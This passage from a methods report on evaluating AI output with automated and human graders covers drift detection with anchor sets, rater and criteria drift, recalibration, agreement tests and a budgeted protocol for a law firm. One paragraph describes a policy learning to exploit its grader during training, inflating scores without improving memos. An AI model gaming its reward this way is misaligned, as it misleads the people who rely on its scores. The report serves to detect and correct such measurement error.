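4. The anchor alarm goes off if the gap from the human scores has changed.
5. If only the system alarm goes off, the system has changed. If only the anchor alarm goes off, the grader has changed. If both do, the verdict is still "grader", unless the anchor alarm comes more than 300 answers after the system alarm.

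The anchors' text and human scores stay the same whatever new answers the product gives, so any change in the gap must come from the grader.

The anchor alarm works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. With scores from 0 to 1, let $g_i = (y_i - h_i + 1)/2$ be the rescaled gap between the grader's score $y_i$ and the human score $h_i$, and let $q$ be its average at the start. To detect a more lenient grader, a stake that starts at 1 grows or shrinks with each anchor:

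$$W_i = W_{i-1}\big(1 + \lambda_i (g_i - q)\big).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier anchors. If the grader hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets, one for each of two directions in each of five rated qualities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the team checks. Suppose $q$ is 0.50 and a new version scores every anchor 0.2 higher, which makes $g_i$ 0.60. If $\lambda_i$ is 1, the stake grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 at the 49th anchor, after 245 new answers.

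The guarantee matters because the usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test on recent scores. On one of Li's two datasets, this practice gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li tested the method on general assistant answers and on summaries, which again are not professional work. Changing the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and the method never attributed it to the system being graded. This last result is partly due to the method's design, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and the new grader was more lenient.

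A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, because it lowers scores and can set off both alarms. The verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. "Grader" counted as correct even in the half of these runs where the system had also got worse, so a team still has to check its product after such a verdict. The anchors must also be rescored often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change of grader to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

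### Human raters and who they are

Human graders also drift, but not in a predictable direction. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) studied examiners in a practical exam for medical students. Between live candidates, the examiners scored videos of earlier performances, and some saw a given video early in the session while others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the average score was 19.9 early and 18.6 late. Since the performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter.

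Scores for the whole exam, most of them for live students, showed no such trend. Earlier studies that Yeates and colleagues review also had conflicting results. In one, scores rose by 0.88% per station, or 8.8% over a ten-station exam, and the researchers suggested fatigue as the cause. In another, scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students. Fatigue might make raters careless and so raise or lower their scores, but none of these studies measured it directly, so a team needs data on its own raters to correct for the time of day.

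Organised scoring programmes seem able to keep drift small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) covers three yearly rounds of school tests in several US states. The company's researchers compared raters' scores with experts' scores on a set of check responses. Raters became slightly harsher on some tasks and more lenient on some essay traits. The cumulative effect on a student's score was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long. The company was assessing a kind of work it sells, though the study appeared in an academic journal.

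Comparing answers in pairs removes the effect of a lawyer becoming stricter over time, but it doesn't help if the lawyer gets tired and starts skimming, or starts to care about different things.

Hiring different graders can look like drift even if no grader's preferences change. Suppose experienced litigators prefer the shorter of two sound memos 70% of the time and junior associates 40%. Replacing half the litigators on a panel with associates would lower the overall rate from 70% to 55%. Lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench* varied with their years in practice, although the most senior group was very small.

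Replacing professionals with cheaper labellers would probably matter more. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians wrote criteria on diet safety both before and after seeing answers, while people who had once consulted a dietitian wrote none at either stage. Before seeing answers, these clients averaged 1.8 criteria on visual formatting, and the dietitians wrote none. The study collected these priorities as written criteria rather than choices between answers, but they would probably affect such choices too. The simplest protection is to have new labellers judge some of the pairs that the previous group has already judged.

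### Criteria drift

Criteria can also change while the same people apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". They watched nine software developers build automated checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of the developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of errors, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two, for example, first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

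Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because they were adapting to the particular outputs. One developer twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades don't prove that a grader's standard has stayed the same.

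Later studies find similar changes among professionals. Dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they read three answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Maths teachers went from no criteria on visual formatting to an average of 1.8. Some of the later criteria caught real dangers, such as an unsuitable diet, but others copied features of the answers. One dietitian read an answer that opened by saying a cereal was a poor choice, then required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. The interviews lasted 90 minutes, so they show the effect of reading a few answers, not how a profession's standards change over years.

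*CLR-voyance* (2026) reports how clinicians edited model-written rubrics for hospital cases. Of 30 criteria they added, 25 were already met by the answer they were reading. *CLR-voyance* plausibly treats these as gaps in the original rubric, but the answer may also have prompted the clinicians to add them. In that case, the new rubric favours answers that resemble the one they read. Clinicians who reviewed spine cases rewrote criteria they thought were wrong, while those who reviewed obesity cases mostly left the rubric alone, so the amount of drift may depend on who reviews it.

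How much experts revise their criteria may also depend on their tools. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, experts made their criteria more descriptive after reviewing them and found cases where they disagreed with the automated grader. But they couldn't see how an edit would change the grader's scores, and they made only minor edits.

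Drift can be much faster when a model revises the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) started from a rubric that passed 97.2% of correct reports. After several rounds of free revision by Claude Opus, the rubric passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because Opus kept adding requirements that reports include advice on how to fix the problem. When Claude Sonnet revised the rubric instead, the pass rate fell to 63.9%.

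Tests written by a model didn't reveal this kind of fault. In a separate attempt to repair a draft rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports, the model wrote 72 test reports and the verdict each should get. The grader agreed with at least 71 of these verdicts in every round, but the draft's pass rate on correct reports didn't improve. The model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard as its rubric. Reports with independent labels revealed the problem immediately.

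### Whether old preference labels go stale

A preference label can become less relevant as the current model's answers stop resembling those in the original pair. Criteria drift makes this worse, because professionals who see better answers may start to care about things they hadn't considered before. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change.

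A preference label can also become wrong if the law changes. Suppose a new statute makes emailed notices valid whatever the contract says. Memo A's advice to wait ten days is now correct and memo B's advice to start again is not, so the lawyer's old preference for B is wrong. If the firm uses a rubric, it can search for the criteria about notice, change them and have the grader mark every old answer again. If it has thousands of preference labels instead, lawyers must reread the pairs to find which labels depended on the old rule. If the statute reverses the right choice in 5% of pairs, the labels on those pairs are all biased towards the old rule, and a reward model can learn that bias.

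Anchors have the same weakness, as Li acknowledges. If the law changes but the grader and the frozen human scores do not, the anchor alarm does not go off. If a new version of the grader applies the new law correctly, the alarm goes off, indicating that the grader has drifted. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors periodically, but did not test how often. For professional work, it would be sensible to rescore them after a new statute or clinical guideline as well as on fixed dates.

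### Fixed versions, anchors and recalibration

The easiest remedy is to keep using one dated version of the grader, but this works only while the provider offers it. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model could score the English essays. A team can avoid this problem by storing an open-weight model.

When the model version changes, both versions can score the same anchor essays. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between Opus versions, took about 100. If the change on individual essays has a standard deviation of 60 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 13, which is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but too large to reliably detect one of 19. With 100 essays, the standard error drops to 6.

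Recalibrating the grader then requires anchors that people have scored. Suppose a law firm accepts memos that score at least 60 out of 100, and its lawyers gave 30 anchor memos an average score of 64. The new version of the grader gives the same memos an average of 52, so the firm adds 12 points to every score from that version. A new memo's raw score of 53 becomes 65, and the memo passes.

The corrected score is still uncertain. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gap between the lawyers and the grader across memos. With $n$ anchors, the typical error of one corrected score is

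$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10, the standard error of a single memo's corrected score is 10.2 points with 30 anchors and would still be 10 with a thousand. If the errors are normally distributed, the lawyers would give a score below 60 to about three in ten memos whose corrected score is 65.

In Sunkavalli's results, the typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points without recalibration. It fell to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, which are the values this formula gives for a $\sigma$ of 159. The error falls little after 30 anchors, which is why 30 to 100 human-scored items are usually enough. Matching the spread of the scores as well as their average lowered the error to 154, though the difference could be due to chance.

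With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After recalibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its pass-or-fail decisions were still wrong.

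## How to run a fair comparison

Suppose a law firm wants to train an assistant that drafts advice on commercial contracts. It has to choose between its lawyers' preference labels and automated rubric grading as the training signal, and it has 950 hours of lawyers' time to test which works better. A hospital with an assistant that drafts clinical advice could follow the same steps with physicians.

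### The panel

The firm first has to decide whose judgement the assistant should follow. The partners who sign the advice, the associates who edit drafts and the clients may want different things from a memo. This firm chooses the judgement of its commercial partners and records that choice before anyone sees a result.

The comparison then needs three groups of lawyers with no overlap. The first group, of twelve lawyers, produces both the preference labels and the rubrics, so differences between the two can't come from using different people. The second is a panel of six partners, whose verdicts are the reference standard. The third judges the trained assistants at the end. If someone who wrote a rubric or labelled preferences also sat on the panel, their rubric or labels would get credit for matching that one person's habits.

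Panel members work without a rubric and have time to check the law. They choose the better memo in each pair, then record for each memo whether they would sign it and whether it contains an error that could seriously harm the client. Their choices favor preference labels because of the circularity problem, so the firm also uses errors planted by lawyers as a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

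### The memos and the four cells

The test has 200 tasks with one pair of memos each. In 100 pairs, both memos come unaltered from models that the firm might use. In the other 100, a lawyer has planted a serious error in one of two sound memos. The unaltered memos contain the errors that matter in practice, but probably too few serious ones. If 2% of memos have a fatal error, the 200 unaltered memos contain about four.

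A comparison should report the miss rate for serious errors separately, because an average over all criteria can hide it. If evaluators plant 100 serious errors and the grader catches them all, its true miss rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier to spot than natural ones.

The sound memo should be the longer one in exactly half of the constructed pairs, and both memos should use the same formatting. A grader that always picks the longer memo, which nearly always worked in *JudgmentBench*, then scores only 50%. The firm can't balance the natural pairs in advance, so it reports results separately for pairs where the panel preferred the longer memo and pairs where it preferred the shorter one.

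To fill the four cells, one lawyer from the first group chooses between the two memos, and another scores both using a rubric that someone else wrote. A single language model does both tasks too. Each cell gives a preferred memo for every pair, with a tied score counting as half. The firm compares these preferences with the panel's choices and the planted errors. It can also have the model choose between the memos with the rubric in view and, separately, give each memo an overall mark without a rubric. Yang and colleagues did not have these two conditions.

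The firm should choose the grader's configuration using separate development tasks and then keep it fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, and list choices that can change a score, including how to score a criterion the grader can't assess. In the two-memo example, suppose the grader can't tell whether memo B warns about breach. Memo B scores 14/25, or 0.56, if the criterion counts as failed, but 14/19, or 0.74, if the program skips it.

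### Experts per pair

Published advice conflicts on how many experts should judge each item. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a fixed budget can give more reproducible results when it is spent on fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two studies measured reproducibility differently.

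For a simple average over $N$ pairs with $K$ judgements each, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{NK}.$$

With 600 judgements in total, the second term is the same for 600 pairs judged once and 200 pairs judged three times, but the first term is three times as large with 200 pairs. More pairs are therefore better for estimating an average. But the firm also needs to know how often partners agree with each other to interpret its other results, and it can't measure this with one judgement per pair. So it has three panel members judge each of the 200 pairs.

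### The alternative annotator test

With three verdicts per pair, the firm can test whether the automated grader represents the panel as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the following procedure for a group of at least three people who judge the same items:

1. Leave out one partner, $j$.
2. For each pair, count how many of the remaining partners agree with the grader and how many agree with partner $j$.
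3. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of pairs on which the grader does at least as well as partner $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which partner $j$ does at least as well as the grader. Ties count in both.
4. The grader beats partner $j$ if the data significantly support $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every partner, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

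Suppose three partners judge the same 100 pairs. The grader matches the other two better than partner 1 does on 15 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The grader therefore does at least as well as partner 1 on 80% of pairs ($\rho^f_1 = 0.80$), and partner 1 does at least as well as the grader on 85% ($\rho^h_1 = 0.85$). Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, because their time is expensive. With that allowance the p-value is about 0.007 and the grader beats partner 1, despite matching the other partners slightly less well. With an allowance of 0.1 the p-value is about 0.20 and the grader does not beat partner 1. A firm that would be liable for bad advice has good reason to choose the smaller allowance, and should do so before it sees the data.

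The test also becomes too easy when experts disagree. If three partners and the grader all judged 100 pairs by tossing coins, the grader would normally pass with an allowance of 0.2, because it would be no worse than the partners. Calderon and colleagues therefore want every report of the test to include how often the experts agree with each other.

Six partners who each see half the pairs don't fit this design neatly. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for panels whose members judge different items. The test repeatedly draws random items with three human judgements each, replaces one judgement with the grader's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if there is 95% confidence that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. If the partners' alpha is 0.40, for example, the most it can fall is to 0.34.

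*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) reports such a swap, without the formal test. Three experts' ratings of the agent's work had an alpha of 0.56. When an automated grader replaced each expert in turn, alpha was 0.59, 0.55 and 0.59.

A margin that depends on how much experts disagree is strict where they nearly always agree. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that its grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, while experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. It describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement. But the grader disagreed with experts 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other, so it would almost certainly fail the test.

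Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of cases. Choosing the best prompt for each case raised this to 47%, though some of the increase may be luck from trying several prompts. About 100 items were often enough.

They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that. The lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench* might also fall below it. Their 55.3% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.11, though they mostly read different versions of the memos.

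A grader can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority. If litigators and deal lawyers on the panel want different things, the firm should test each group separately, which requires three judgements per pair from each group.

### Correcting a known error rate

Once the firm has chosen a grader, it will want to use it on thousands of memos that no partner reads. Suppose the grader passes 70% of them. The panel data show that it passes 90% of the memos partners would sign (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and fails 70% of those they would reject (its specificity, $q_0$). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical screening. With $\hat p$ as the observed pass rate, the estimated true rate is

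$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.70 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.67.$$

As a check, if partners would sign 67% of memos, the grader passes 90% of those, or about 60% of all memos. It also wrongly passes 30% of the remaining third, or about 10% of all memos, so its overall pass rate is about 70%.

The grader also multiplies the true difference between two assistants by the denominator, 0.60. If partners would sign 60% of one assistant's memos and 70% of another's, the grader passes 66% and 72%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator would be only 0.15, and the correction would multiply any error in the pass rate nearly sevenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with graders this weak.

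The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the firm estimates the grader's error rates from a limited number of memos. Suppose the firm uses 200 memos for this, of which partners would sign half, and the grader then marks 1,000 more. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. If partners instead marked 200 random memos by the assistant being assessed, and the firm ignored the grader, the standard error would be 3.3 points. In this case the correction saves money only if the firm reuses the error rates for several assistants.

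Reusing the grader's old error rates is risky during training. Suppose the policy learns to exploit the grader, and the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while the true pass rate stays at 67%. The grader now passes 77% of memos, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 78%, an apparent gain of 11 points even though the memos have not improved. The firm should therefore estimate the error rates again at each stage of training it wants to report.

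### Combining many automated grades with a few expert ones

If partners can mark some of the current assistant's memos, prediction-powered inference makes better use of their time. The firm takes the partners' average on a random sample and adjusts it by how typical the sample looks to the grader:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Suppose partners would sign 64 of 100 sampled memos, and the grader passes 68% of the sample and 70% of 900 other memos. The sample seems slightly weaker than the rest, so the estimate should rise from 64% by the two-point gap times a weight, λ, which depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the partners'. With the error rates above, λ is about 0.57 and the estimate is 65.1%. The standard error falls from 4.8 points to 3.9, about what 150 partner-marked memos would give without the grader.

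The grader's constant leniency cancels out, because it affects both pass rates equally. The formula assumes that the firm picks the sample at random. If partners mark only memos that look suspicious, the firm needs a version of the formula that accounts for this selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reviews such versions.

The saving in human labels is much smaller for preferences, where automated graders agree less with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. If both options win equally often, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. Even with unlimited automated grades, 100 human labels would then be only as informative as about 116 human labels alone.

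Very small samples can also give misleading intervals. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method with labels for 5% of the items to rank models on questions with known answers. On two of the three benchmarks, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time.

### Telling 66% from 71%

Suppose the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in *GDPval*, between 66% agreement for the grader and 71% for a second expert, at the usual 5% significance level. If it measured the two rates on separate sets of pairs, each set would need

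$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.71 \times 0.29)}{(0.71 - 0.66)^2} \approx 1{,}350.$$

It's cheaper to measure both on the same pairs, the approach that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes in its sample-size calculations. One lawyer's choice serves as the reference, and the firm checks whether the grader and a second lawyer match it. Only pairs on which exactly one of them matches provide information about the gap. If those are 30% of the total (an assumption), the firm needs

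$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.30 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 930.$$

This still assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same task usually aren't. With $m$ pairs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of pairs is multiplied by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten pairs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the firm would need nearly 1,800 pairs. At ten minutes per choice, having two lawyers judge every pair would take about 600 hours of their combined time.

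More pairs can't make up for too few tasks. With 30 tasks and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of pairs would give no more information than 300 independent pairs. The effect of correlation can be much larger than in this example. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each programming task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end 13 runs gave barely more information than one.

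With 200 tasks and one pair per task, the firm can detect a gap of about 12 points between two cells if exactly one of the cells is right on 40% of pairs. A 12-point gap is about the size of the lawyers' advantage from comparing in *JudgmentBench*. A five-point gap that isn't statistically significant wouldn't show that the two methods are equally good.

### Resampling tasks and raters

Confidence intervals for such results usually come from the bootstrap, in which a program redraws the data at random many times and records how much the result varies. Redrawing whole memos, rather than single marks, avoids treating 15 marks on one memo as 15 separate pieces of evidence. When Rao and Callison-Burch added examples to a grader's prompt, the change corrected 54 of 819 marks on chemistry answers and made 32 others wrong. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it treats the marks as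 independent. Because several marks came from each student's answer, the researchers reported the gain without claiming significance.

Lawyers also have habits that affect all their judgements. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for raters' habits raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20 on one dataset.

Yang and colleagues redrew lawyers, and then tasks within each lawyer's work. Because each lawyer's tasks are redrawn separately, nearly all 30 tasks appear in every round, so their intervals mostly reflect the choice of lawyers. For its own test, the firm can redraw both:

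1. Draw 200 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw lawyers from each group in the same way.
3. Count each judgement as often as its task and its lawyer came up, multiplied together.
4. Recalculate the accuracy of all four cells and the differences between them.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of each difference as its interval.

With only six partners on the panel, the interval is a rough guide to how a different panel would have judged.

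### One budget for both signals

For the two methods to cost the same, they must use equal hours from the same lawyers. All the times in this budget are assumptions. Reading two 1,250-word memos takes about ten minutes.

| Work | Amount | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels for training | 1,200 | 10 min | 200 |
| Rubrics for training | 400 | 30 min | 200 |
| Rubrics for the test | 200 | 30 min | 100 |
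| Planted errors | 100 | 30 min | 50 |
| Panel verdicts | 600 | 20 min | 200 |
| Lawyers' choices and rubric scores in the test | 600 | 10 min | 100 |
| Blind comparisons after training | 600 | 10 min | 100 |
| Total | | | 950 |

The number of labels or rubrics that 200 hours buys depends heavily on the time each takes.

| Use of 200 hours | Time each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels at the median speed in *JudgmentBench* | 1.92 min | 6,250 |
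| Preference labels with full reading | 10 min (assumed) | 1,200 |
| Preference labels on work like that in *GDPval* | Over 60 min | Under 200 |
| Corrections to model-written rubrics | 30 min (assumed) | 400 |
| Rubrics from scratch | 3 hours (assumed) | 67 |

A rubric works only for the task it was written for, so 67 rubrics may cover too few kinds of advice. A reward model trained on expert preference labels can score answers to any task, at least until the policy's answers change too much, but 1,200 labels may be too few to train a good one.

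The budget should also include computing costs, though they are probably small. If training takes ten passes over 400 rubrics with 15 criteria each, and the policy generates 16 answers per rubric on each pass, the grader marks 960,000 criteria. At an assumed tenth of a cent per mark, that costs $960, or about five hours of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour.

### Training on each signal

The four cells show which method tracks the panel on existing memos. To find out which trains a better assistant, the firm has to train one policy on the labels and another on the rubrics. Both should start from the same model and use the same algorithm. Each policy can train on every task its signal covers, since broader coverage is part of what the firm paid for. Comparing both with a third policy, trained on the grader's plain ratings without any expert input, would show whether the lawyers' work improved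 the assistant.

The reward model and the rubric grader should be built on the same language model, because Liu and colleagues found that changing the grader alone made a large difference. The firm should also apply the same length penalty to all its policies, which can keep differences in answer length from making the comparison unfair. When Liu and colleagues used a length penalty with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average answer fell from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

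The firm saves each policy early, midway and late in training, matching the points by KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing at several points matters because one signal might produce faster gains and then a decline. At each point, lawyers from the third group compare memos by the two main policies on 200 new tasks, without knowing which policy wrote each memo. They also record any serious errors.

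With 200 comparisons, the firm has about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%. For the same chance of detecting a preference of 55% to 45%, it would need about 785 comparisons. Testing three points raises the risk of a false positive, so the firm should either name one of them as decisive in advance or use a correction such as Holm's, which compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes Holm's method.

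Two training runs can also differ by chance. Liu and colleagues repeated their science runs with five random seeds. The firm can likewise train each policy five times and take the memos for a different 40 of the 200 tasks from each run, which uses no more of its lawyers' time.

If the labels match the panel better but the rubrics produce the better assistant, the firm should choose the rubrics, because it is buying a training signal and the panel test was only a cheaper way to predict which option would produce the better assistant.

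### Objections

At $200 an hour, the lawyers' time costs $190,000, more than many firms would spend on choosing a method. A firm that only wants to know whether an automated grader can replace its lawyers' choices could have three lawyers judge 100 pairs, which takes 50 hours, and run the alternative annotator test. For a firm with just one specialist, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the model or a group of non-specialists comes closer to the specialist's judgements. This check is weaker because a model can easily beat non-specialists who judge poorly. A firm can't learn from either test which signal trains a better assistant.

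Experts sometimes disagree too much for any panel to be a standard, and the protocol can reveal this early. If the partners' alpha on the first 50 pairs is below 0.2, the firm should stop and look for the reason. The tasks may leave out facts that the partners then have to guess, which the firm can fix. If the partners want different things, an assistant trained on their pooled judgements may satisfy none of them, and the firm would do better to decide which practice to follow.

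The hardest dispute arises when rubrics lose and their supporters say, perhaps rightly, that better rubrics would have won. But rubric writers who revise after reading the test memos will add criteria that fit those memos. The firm can let them revise freely on development tasks, within their 200 hours, and then freeze both the rubrics and the instructions for writing them. Whoever builds the reward model gets the same freedom on the same tasks. The firm can also keep 50 of the 200 test tasks sealed, so that a revised method gets one more fair trial.

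The result applies only to the rubrics tested. Patel and colleagues found that independently written rubrics for the same question differed by several criteria, so another team's rubrics might have done better or worse. Having two lawyers write separate rubrics for 30 of the test tasks would take an extra 15 hours and show how often the choice of author changes which memo scores higher.
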